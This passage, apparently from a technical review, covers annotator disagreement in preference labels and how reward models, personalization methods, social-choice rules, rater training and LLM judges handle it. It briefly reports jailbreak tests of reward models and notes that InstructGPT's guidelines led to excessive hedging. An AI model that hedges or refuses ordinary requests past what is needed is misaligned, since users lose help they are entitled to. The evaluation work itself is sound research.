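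### When annotators have to pick one answer

Some apparent disagreement arises because the form accepts only one answer. Suppose ten annotators all think a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. If each picks a label at random, the vote may split 5 to 5 even though all ten have the same opinion. The vote would also split 5 to 5 if five annotators firmly believed the comment was toxic and five firmly believed it was not.

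Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate this effect from careless errors and from real differences in interpretation. They prove that even if annotators never make errors, forced answers can't reveal how many people found both options reasonable. The form has to let annotators express every combination of reasonable options, for example by adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no".

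Repeating a forced question doesn't fully solve the problem. Undecided annotators who pick at random will look inconsistent, while those who always answer "not toxic" when in doubt will seem to have a firm opinion. Similarly, if undecided annotators tend to pick the longer response, a reward model could learn to score longer responses higher, even though none of those annotators thought the longer response was better.

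In simulations where Guerdan and colleagues used human ratings to choose among model judges, one rating per item on a complete form worked as well as three on a form that forced a choice. When they compared five judges on real toxicity data, the usual way of choosing picked one that performed 34% worse than the best. That figure depends partly on an assumption about how often people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", because the data contained only forced answers.

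### Strain that affects many annotators at once

Repeated judgments can also mislead if the same conditions distort both answers. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that stress changes what annotators reward, annotators who were under stress both times would look consistent. They suggest that the stress could come from distressing responses or carry over from other work, such as content moderation. Unlike the effect of a bad mood on one day, this shift could last for weeks and affect many people who work for the same employer.

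In their model, the probability of preferring a response depends on the annotator's state, and the reward model learns the average over all states. Suppose annotators normally prefer a comforting answer to a neutral one 50% of the time, but do so 80% of the time under strain. If strained annotators provide 30% of the labels, the comforting answer is preferred 59% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives it a reward about 0.36 higher than the neutral answer's.

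The data needed to test this hypothesis are mostly missing. Public preference data sets usually don't record annotators' psychological state, what they had read earlier, their workload or breaks, or how the employer assigned tasks. Many don't reliably identify annotators either.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for auditing publicly available models, partly by looking for unusually quick and intense emotional validation in their responses. This style would be weak evidence of annotator distress, because annotators who weren't distressed might also prefer warm answers. A developer with access to work records could run a stronger test. It could give the same people the same pairs after ordinary weeks and after weeks of distressing work, then check whether their choices shift in the same direction.

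## Reward models that represent disagreement instead of averaging it

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so it has to merge annotators' preferences even when those preferences are stable and differ between annotators. Suppose 60 people value response A more than response B by 1 unit, and 40 people value B more than A by 4 units. If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes scores A about 0.4 higher than B. But on average, the 100 people value B more by (40 × 4 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 1 unit.

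Votes reflect how strongly people feel only when people choose inconsistently. If each person chose by the Bradley-Terry rule instead, the 60 would pick A 73% of the time and the 40 would pick B 98% of the time, so B would win 55% of the votes. But this effect soon levels off, because someone who prefers B by 40 units picks it barely more often than someone who prefers it by 4.

### The voting rule inside an ordinary reward model

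*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when something that affects the judgments is hidden from a pooled reward model, such as who the annotator was, the model's scores rank responses by their Borda count. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others.

A third response shows how this differs from a simple majority. Suppose the 60 people rank the responses A, B, C and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

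| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Response B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Response C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B has the highest Borda count. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives scores of about 1.55 to B, 1.24 to A and 0 to C. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although B wins only 40% of those comparisons. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B.

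The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Real projects compare a few responses per prompt and often choose them deliberately, so their reward models follow the rule only roughly. The example still shows that the choice of responses can affect which group's favorite scores higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average value from comparisons alone. In the first example, dividing the 40 people's values by ten changes nobody's vote but makes A the better response on average. A Borda count avoids this problem by using each person's own ranking. It is equivalent to converting everyone's values to percentiles and averaging those, which reduces the influence of extreme preferences.

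The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score such information low, although a minority badly needs it. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Noise is less of a problem, because if hidden influences add the same kind of random error to every response independently, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Pooling therefore suits annotators who have the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes, but it is much harder to defend when the rater-by-item interaction is large.

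### A mean and a spread for each response

One alternative is to have the reward model output a range of values for each response. In the simpler version of distributional preference learning, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of a choice is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values, so it can represent a response that half the annotators love and half hate.

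Both versions need only one label per pair and no information about the annotator. They treat the values of the two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. An annotator who likes lists will like both responses if both contain lists, and neither version can represent that correlation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which pairs were which. To measure the effect of hidden influences, they calculated the share of the variance in values that comes from differences between the responses' means, much like the generalizability coefficient for one rater. With the mean-and-spread version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined.

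The drop is expected, since combining two criteria should produce more disagreement. But the levels are hard to interpret, because the version with fixed values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data. Hidden influences account for 11% or 37% of the variance in the helpfulness labels, depending on the version.

The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model cautious. They ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their values, which for a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores −1.7, so it ranks below one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 0.8. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

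| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

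All of the improvement comes from the cautious ranking, since the same models do worse than the ordinary model when they rank by the mean.

The spread doesn't separate noise from differences in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count inconsistent judgment as a hidden influence, so a response that people misread gets a wide spread just as a divisive one does. If annotators make mistakes equally often on all responses, every spread grows by a similar amount and caution does little harm. But if they make more mistakes on long technical answers, a cautious reward model will penalize those answers for being hard to judge.

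### Why the spread needs anchors

The model has to infer both a lead and a spread from one number, the vote split. If 69% of annotators prefer $i$ to $j$, the lead could be 1 with a combined spread of 2, or 2 with a combined spread of 4. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This rescaling wouldn't affect the ranking within one prompt. But annotators don't compare responses to different prompts, so the scale could vary from prompt to prompt, as the zero point can.

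Their variance-aware model fixes the scale with anchors, two extra labels that record whether a response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If a response clears the low bar with probability 84% and the high bar with probability 16%, the bars must lie one standard deviation below and above its mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the bars are only half a standard deviation away, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, for bars $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that a response clears with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$,

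$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

Fang and colleagues trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the ordinary model scored 71.7% and a model with a mean and a spread scored 73.2%. Models with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on where the anchors came from, and using only half of the anchors reduced accuracy only slightly. But on a second test, PPE-P, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 data, anchors raised accuracy on both tests, by up to 4.4 points on RewardBench and 2.1 on PPE-P.

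We can learn little about human disagreement from these gains, because no humans supplied the anchors. An existing reward model or a model judge scored each response once, and the researchers then set the two bars at fixed points in the distribution of scores. The scores contain information about quality that the ordinary models never received, so a fairer comparison would give those models the same information.

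Human anchors would be more informative about disagreement, but they would reintroduce differences in leniency. A severe annotator would set the bars higher, and the model would count differences in severity as part of each response's spread. Correcting each annotator's offset, as Raj does for PRISM, would remove some of these differences, but only for annotators who have judged enough responses.

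### A reward that depends on the person

A spread shows that people disagree about a response but not which people like it. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) try to predict each person's choices. Their method, VPL, is the one that did worse than a pooled reward model on PRISM. An encoder takes several choices a person has already made and summarizes them as a list of numbers, $z$. The reward for response $i$ becomes $r(i,z)$, which depends on the person as well as the response, and the Bradley-Terry rule applies as before.

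Training adjusts the encoder and the reward together to predict the person's other choices. It also penalizes summaries that differ greatly from a standard bell curve. The penalty works like shrinkage, because a person whose choices reveal little gets a summary close to everyone else's.

The method assumes that raters differ because they have stable tastes, that a few choices are enough to reveal those tastes, and that people in the training data have similar ones. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a new user could answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey.

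They tested it on simulated users, some of whom always chose the response that a language model had scored as more helpful, while others always chose the one it had scored as more honest. With two types of user, accuracy rose from 49.8% for an ordinary reward model to 74.8%. With four types, it rose from 53.5% to 61.5%. The first gain is so large partly because the researchers removed the pairs on which the users agreed. If two equally common types always choose opposite responses, a model that gives each response a single score can't be right more than half the time.

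Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of the answers that described each user. The method still beat the ordinary model with 25% of them reversed, and matched it at 50%, when the answers contained no information. Abercrombie and colleagues' repeated judgments imply a slip rate of about 15%, which is well below 25%. But unlike real people, the simulated users followed their type perfectly apart from the reversed answers.

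In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the method can stop personalizing without any obvious sign. With four types of simulated user, the encoder gave every user the same summary. They suggest that the reward model can predict choices fairly well from the response text alone, while noisy choices make the summaries unreliable, so the model learns to ignore the summaries.

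To fix this, they pair each user with an imaginary user who makes the opposite choice on every pair, and train the encoder to produce opposite summaries of the two. The table shows accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distributional preference learning | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
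| VPL with invented opposites | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With two types of users, VPL's summaries varied from user to user, but its predictions were no more accurate than the ordinary model's. A developer who wants to know whether personalization works therefore has to check whether the summaries improve predictions, not just whether they vary.

When the differences between users are noise, ignoring the summaries does little harm, because the result is an ordinary pooled model. The remedy may remove some of that protection, because it trains the encoder to give opposite summaries to a user's choices and the reverse of those choices, even when the choices are random. Another part of the method reduces the influence of uninformative summaries, which may limit the damage.

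### Newer tests of personalized rewards

Personalization has proved harder with real people, such as those who returned for PRISM-X, than with simulated users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met a list of that user's requirements and another that avoided them.

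Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the reward models and model judges they compared, picked the right response at most 75.9% of the time in any subject area. When the researchers gave it the actual requirements, it was right 98 to 99% of the time. The 75.9% doesn't test their conclusion that current reward models can't infer what individual users want, because the models received no information about the user in that comparison. The models probably beat chance because the preferred responses were also somewhat better in general. On questions about society and culture, human raters gave the preferred responses an average of 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30.

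The results with user histories are better evidence of a shortfall. When the researchers added a user's past questions to the input of general reward models, accuracy fell. It usually recovered, and sometimes rose above its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements. Among personalized models with 8 billion parameters, a description of the user helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, but the best result was 70.5%, below Gemini 3 Flash's result without any information about the user. With 3 billion parameters, the description lowered the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model by one to three points.

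No method that relies on a user's history is likely to reach the 98 to 99%. That figure shows that the pairs are clear once the requirements are known, but a user's past questions may not reveal what they want from the next answer.

More accurate reward models may not produce better answers either. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among responses and to train a small language model, then scored the results against the users' requirements. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and those scores was only 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. The least accurate reward model came second in both. Raj cites similarly low rank correlations, from 0.08 to 0.31, on another benchmark for personalization.

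### Training for the worst-off group

Some AI systems have to give everyone the same answer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training such a system to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They first sort annotators into groups by taste. Starting with several reward models, they assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle. They then train the AI system, $\pi$, to solve

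$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$ and the last term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. At each step, training raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

The method assumes that rater variance comes mostly from a few groups with consistent tastes. It requires a record of who gave each label, but it may need only a few labels per person if such groups exist. Suppose there are two groups, and annotators choose against their own group's taste 15% of the time. Assigning each annotator to a group by their majority choice on three pairs where the groups disagree would misplace 6% of annotators. Using five pairs would misplace 3%.

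Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. As one group came to outnumber the other by ten to one, an ordinary reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%. They then trained AI systems in different ways and compared each with the model it started from. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each trained system better than that starting model on one of their three data sets.

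| Training | Wins by the first group's preferences | Wins by the second group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| For the worst-off group | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The new method appears to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with a baseline that did too. The new method did better for both groups on all three data sets, but usually by only one to four points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

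The method also depends on information that comparisons don't contain. Suppose the 60 people in the first example value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 value A at 5 and B at 9. The worst-off group gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so the rule picks A. Now add 5 to all of the first group's values and subtract 5 from all of the second's. Nobody's preferences change, but the worst-off group now gets 0 from A and 4 from B, so the rule picks B. Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't set the zero point. A developer has to decide how to line up the groups' scores, and that decision can determine which group counts as worst off.

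Noise could do more damage here than in the other two designs. If the software is set to find two groups among annotators who share a taste, it will split them by their random errors. If one group clicked at random, its reward model will give every response about the same score. Training can't raise that score, so this group could remain the worst off while the system learns nothing useful from it. Before using the method, a developer should check that the groups also predict choices that weren't used to form them, preferably including repeated judgments.

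### Whose preferences should a shared model follow?

An assistant that serves one person can treat that person's taste as signal, just as an employer can when hiring someone to work for a particular supervisor. A model that gives everyone the same answer needs a rule for combining tastes, and better statistical methods can't determine which rule to use. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) shows this for two rules, maximizing average welfare and maximizing the welfare of the worst-off party. In its analysis, the error shrinks at the same rate for both as data accumulate, so the choice between them is mainly a choice of social goal.

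*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a decision. It could help them decide who gives feedback, what they are asked and how to combine the answers. An ordinary reward model already combines the answers by a default rule, and in the example with three responses, other rules would give a different result.

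| Rule | Chosen response | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| A majority prefers it to each alternative | A | Each person's preferences |
| Highest Borda count | B | Each person's preferences, and which responses to include |
| Highest average value | B | Strength of preference, in units that are comparable between people |
| Best for the worst-off group | A or B | The same, plus a common zero point |

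(The last two rows use the values from the first example, with C worth much less than B to everyone.)

Listing the properties a rule should have can help in choosing among such rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes proofs that standard alignment methods violate some of these properties. One natural requirement is that a response should win if a majority prefers it to every alternative. The Borda count violates this requirement in the example, though people who care about strong minority preferences may still consider B the better choice.

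The rule also affects whether annotators have a reason to be honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under a Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40% and A wins with 60%. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users rating a public chatbot might.

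Conitzer and colleagues also worry that feedback from diverse people could make a system's behavior inconsistent. Pooling the feedback doesn't remove that risk, because the Borda winner can change when the set of alternatives in the data changes. A developer who states the rule openly can at least test for this.

### One standard for facts and safety

Personal taste should probably not affect the reward on questions of fact or safety. If two annotators disagree about whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine, at least one of them is wrong, and a reward that adapts to each user could favor whatever answer that user already believes. A user may also want something that would harm other people, whose preferences aren't in the user's profile. Ma and colleagues similarly treat factual accuracy and harmlessness as qualities every response should have and leave the rest to individual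 taste.

The jailbreak results support modeling safety separately from helpfulness. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together. In the combined data, a response's helpfulness could outweigh its harm. A developer could use a separate safety model to rule out harmful responses, then choose the most helpful of the rest.

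One objection is that this requires knowing which criterion each annotator applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators may read the same instructions differently, so a developer may not be able to separate the labels by criterion. They propose the cautious ranking for such cases, but it let through more than three times as many harmful responses as training on the harmlessness labels alone.

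Another objection is that people also disagree about what is harmful, as the ratings in PluriHarms show, so somebody still has to choose the single standard. Conitzer and colleagues raise this issue about constitutional AI, in which a language model gives the feedback by following a written list of principles. If the list is meant to represent the public, whoever writes it needs a way to combine the public's views. A single standard still requires a collective choice, but people make it once, in the open, instead of separately for every pair of responses.

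The case for one standard is therefore strongest for checkable facts and serious harm to third parties. It is weaker for offense or excessive caution, where reasonable people differ and the user bears most of the consequences. Even with facts, a single standard of accuracy doesn't determine which ones to mention. The college chatbot should give every student the same figures for the Pell Grant but bring the grant up with those who might need it.

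## Training raters, changing scales and using model judges

Averaging, correcting and modeling all start from judgments that raters have already made. Wang, Myeong and Oswald (2024), in *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart*, argue that employers should instead reduce rater effects at the source, by defining good performance carefully and training raters before they score anyone. Correcting for leniency requires many ratings from each rater and doesn't change the differing standards behind the scores. Averaging costs more with each added rater and works only if the view the raters share is right.

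### Teaching raters a common standard

Psychologists first tried rater error training, in which a trainer describes leniency and halo and tells raters to avoid them. This reduced both errors but had almost no effect on accuracy. Raters who spread out their scores can still give the high ones to the wrong people.

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, used a typical 45-minute version. The trainer read out definitions of five qualities, such as decisiveness, and described good and bad examples of each. Participants then watched a practice video, rated the manager in it and compared their ratings on a blackboard. Finally, the trainer told them what score the manager should have received and why.

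Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed the effects of four kinds of training on halo, leniency and two types of accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated that review in *Rater training revisited* with more than four times as many studies, and found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to frame-of-reference training, a general video about appraisal, or the same video plus a rating form with examples of good and bad behavior. The students then rated two managers on video, and the researchers compared their ratings with scores that three experienced assessors had agreed on.

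| | General video only | Frame-of-reference training | Form with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gain, in standard deviations | – | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Error in the overall level of scores, in points | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gain, in standard deviations | – | 0.68 | 0.33 |

(The correlations assume that the published averages, one of which is above 1, went through the usual transformation. The gains come from the published averages and standard deviations.)

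Data pooled from four experiments of this kind, with 471 students, show which parts of the variance changed.

| Share of variance (%) | Untrained raters | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the good and the poor manager | 33.5 | 54.6 |
| Rater-by-manager interaction | 22.8 | 13.0 |
| Reactions to particular qualities, and noise | 39.3 | 25.9 |

Training therefore reduced the interaction, which correcting for leniency cannot do. If we ignore smaller effects, the generalizability coefficient for one rater rises from about 0.35 to 0.58. Researchers chose the two videos for their contrast, so both figures would be lower for managers who were more alike. Most of the improvement was in ratings of the poor manager, whom untrained raters scored too high. Trained and untrained raters scored the good manager about equally.

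These results may apply better to annotators than to supervisors, because everyone in the experiments watched the same videos, just as annotators read the same responses. Training can't show supervisors the work they missed. The provisional reliability of 0.80 for raters who watch the same work together suggests how much it matters that raters see the same work.

But accuracy in these experiments means agreement with experts who hold the standard that the trainer taught. If the experts overlook something, trained raters will learn to overlook it too. Agreement among raters and accuracy can also depend on different parts of the training. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested those parts separately and found that practice ratings and feedback made raters more accurate, while teaching the content of the standard made them agree more but did not itself improve their accuracy.

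*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* (Maniar) randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, but a trial with about two dozen people in each group could also easily miss a moderate benefit.

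### Putting the standard on the form

A company that collects 360-degree feedback can't easily train every boss, peer and subordinate who fills in a questionnaire. It can change the questionnaire, but decades of redesign had produced such disappointing results that Landy and Farr proposed a moratorium on such research in 1980. Hoffman and colleagues think this pessimism went too far. Most earlier researchers had judged a new scale by whether it reduced leniency and halo, and both are poor guides to accuracy.

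One popular design ties a specific behavior to each point on the scale. This makes it unclear which score to give an employee who has done both the behavior listed at 2 and the one listed at 4. Hoffman and colleagues designed a form that defines each quality and gives examples of effective and ineffective behavior, without linking them to particular scores.

They compared this new form with a standard one in a program for working managers. Supervisors and subordinates rated 131 managers on the standard form in 2004 and 2005, and 190 others on the new form from 2006 to 2008. The comparison uses the 25 questions that appeared on both forms, which covered seven qualities.

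| | Standard form | Form with definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to particular qualities | 19% | 31% |
| Variance due to the source of the rating | 32% | 30% |
| Error | 50% | 40% |
| Average correlation between qualities | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Raters distinguished better between qualities, and their scores contained less noise. But the general impression of the manager, in the second row, hardly changed. Each manager had only one supervisor, so that row also includes the supervisor's personal view, a problem Mount and colleagues had pointed out earlier. The new form therefore seems to have made feedback more specific but not much less dependent on who gave it. The managers also differed between the two periods, so some of the change may not be due to the form.

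Asking raters several questions instead of one also helps a little. In ratings collected for research, it raises the reliability of overall performance scores by about 0.07.

### When ratings have consequences

The purpose of the ratings seems to affect their reliability more than the number of questions does. Across more than 200 samples, the average correlation between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance was 0.61 when researchers had collected the ratings for a study, but only 0.45 when an organization had collected them for decisions such as pay and promotion. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging ratings from three supervisors in the first case and five in the second. The gap was just as wide among questionnaires with several questions, so shorter forms don't explain it. Speer and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.07 for direct supervisors.

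A supervisor whose rating affects someone's pay may want to motivate that person, avoid a quarrel or keep the peace in the team. These motives vary by supervisor and by employee, so they add to both leniency and interaction. However, the studies didn't assign purposes at random, and organizations that rate for pay may differ in other ways from those that take part in research.

Annotators lack supervisors' motives for distorting ratings, such as sparing an employee's feelings, but their own incentives can also distort labels. Annotators who are paid per label earn more by reading less, which adds noise. If a company checks their labels against those of other annotators, they do better by predicting the majority label than by reporting their own view.

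Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer response B, and everyone can guess which is more popular. If they all try to match the majority, A gets every vote. With their true preferences, the Bradley-Terry model would have given A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's, but no finite difference fits a unanimous vote. Rewarding agreement can therefore make annotators look more united than they are, whereas the stakes in performance appraisal seem to make supervisors disagree more. A developer could avoid this by checking annotators only on questions with a clear right answer and telling them that their preferences on other questions won't affect their pay.

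### Clearer criteria or fewer considerations?

Annotation projects can use similar methods. Written guidelines and rubrics that divide an overall judgment into specific questions are like the form with definitions and examples. Calibration rounds, in which annotators label the same examples and then discuss their differences, are like frame-of-reference training. If McCusker and Hauenstein's result carries over to annotation, a longer guideline document would mainly make annotators' labels more alike, while practice with feedback would improve accuracy more.

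A guideline could easily raise agreement on preferences. Response length was a cause of about 40% of the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified. A rule to prefer the shorter of two equally complete responses would settle many of these, whether or not users like short responses.

Telling annotators to ignore a legitimate consideration can raise agreement while making the labels worse. Suppose annotators judge responses on accuracy and warmth, and users care about both. Of 100 units of variance in annotators' scores, 40 come from a shared judgment of accuracy, 20 from a shared judgment of warmth, 20 from personal tastes in warmth and 20 from noise. A new guideline then tells annotators to ignore warmth.

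| | Before the guideline | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 60 |
| Correlation between two annotators | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of one annotator with what users value on average | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| The same for the average of unlimited annotators | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Agreement alone doesn't show whether a guideline improved the labels. A guideline that taught annotators to spot factual errors could make the labels better, but one that didn't improve them could raise agreement by the same amount. To tell the difference, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels. The developer could plant known errors and see whether annotators catch more of them after training, or ask people who haven't read the guidelines which responses they prefer. The second test might have revealed the excessive hedging in InstructGPT, whose contractors were told to reward humility.

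### Estimating quality and severity together

Some projects combine a better scale with a statistical correction. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual yes-or-no question about hate speech with ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They collected answers from 11,143 annotators on 50,070 comments and analyzed them with the many-facet Rasch model.

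The model applies to answers in ordered categories, such as "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". It gives the odds that rater $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, chooses category $k$ instead of the one just below:

$$\frac{P(\text{category } k)}{P(\text{category } k-1)} = e^{\,h_n - d_i - s_j - t_k}$$

Here $h_n$ is how hateful the comment is, and $d_i$ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. The rater's severity is $s_j$, and $t_k$ is the extra step needed to reach category $k$. In this setting, a severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

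Suppose the question can only be answered yes or no, and both $d_i$ and $t_k$ are 0. For a comment with a score of 1, a rater of average severity says yes 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 says yes 50% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 says yes 88% of the time. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with the rater's severity in place of the second response's score.

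Software estimates all these quantities at once, which requires different raters to judge some of the same comments. If two raters answer questions about the same comments and one says yes less often, that rater is more severe. The model can then adjust that rater's answers about comments the other never saw. Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator 26 comments, six from a common reference set and 20 assigned to overlap with other annotators' comments. Their estimates of severity had a reliability of 94%. PRISM has no such overlap, which is why severity is so hard to measure there.

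The model also changes what counts as a good annotator. Kennedy and colleagues point out that two raters of different severity should give different answers to the same question, so disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. Each rater does need to apply a steady standard. They add that reliability and freedom from bias are separate, because several raters can agree on a biased judgment.

However, the formula has no term for the rater-by-item interaction, so it assumes that, apart from chance, all raters would put the comments in the same order. A rater who is lenient only toward insults against one group will fit the model badly. Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit, among other checks, to remove annotators who seemed to give poor-quality labels. This is a reasonable way to catch careless clicking, but it could also remove someone with a consistent minority view.

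### How severe are model judges?

A developer can avoid some of the problems with human raters by using a language model as the judge. A model judge doesn't get tired, and it can score every item, which makes rater effects much easier to measure. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score the same 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The whole study, which also included English essays, cost about $460.

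The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have missed the difference in severity. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the model judges were spread over 15 to 33% of it. A range across 11 judges is expected to be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times larger for the models than for the humans.

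Severity changed with each new version of a model.

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a developer labels half of a data set with one version of a model judge and the other half with the next, a reward model trained on the scores could learn the difference between the versions as if it were a difference in quality. Pairwise labels avoid most of this problem. For scores, Sunkavalli suggests having each new version rescore a fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift needed about 100.

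Correcting for severity removes only part of a judge's error. Using 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and fitting a slope as well reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error is in the human scores, and much of the rest is probably the judge's idiosyncratic scoring of particular essays. The correction may not transfer to a new task, since rewording the English instructions substantially changed which judges were most severe.

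Models may differ less in severity when they are given examples of scored work. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, gave seven models detailed rubrics and sample essays at several score levels before the models graded essays in Chinese. The models differed less in average severity than two human raters did. But two people are too few to estimate well how much human raters vary, and the models' severity changed from one essay task to another.

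Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put nine newer models on the human scale from the hate speech project in *Rating the Raters*. A scale built from the models' answers alone ranked comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.92). But the models needed stronger evidence than people did before reporting dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. In a set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe.

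Their study also shows that models can agree with one another without using the five points of a scale as five levels. The models agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.76. In a working five-point scale, each step up requires a more hateful comment than the step before. For the questions on violence, dehumanization and genocide, the steps came out in the wrong order, which happens when judges seldom use some of the middle options. Human annotators had the same trouble with the question on genocide, and the scale's designers had reduced its five answers to two.

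### Do model judges show more halo than people?

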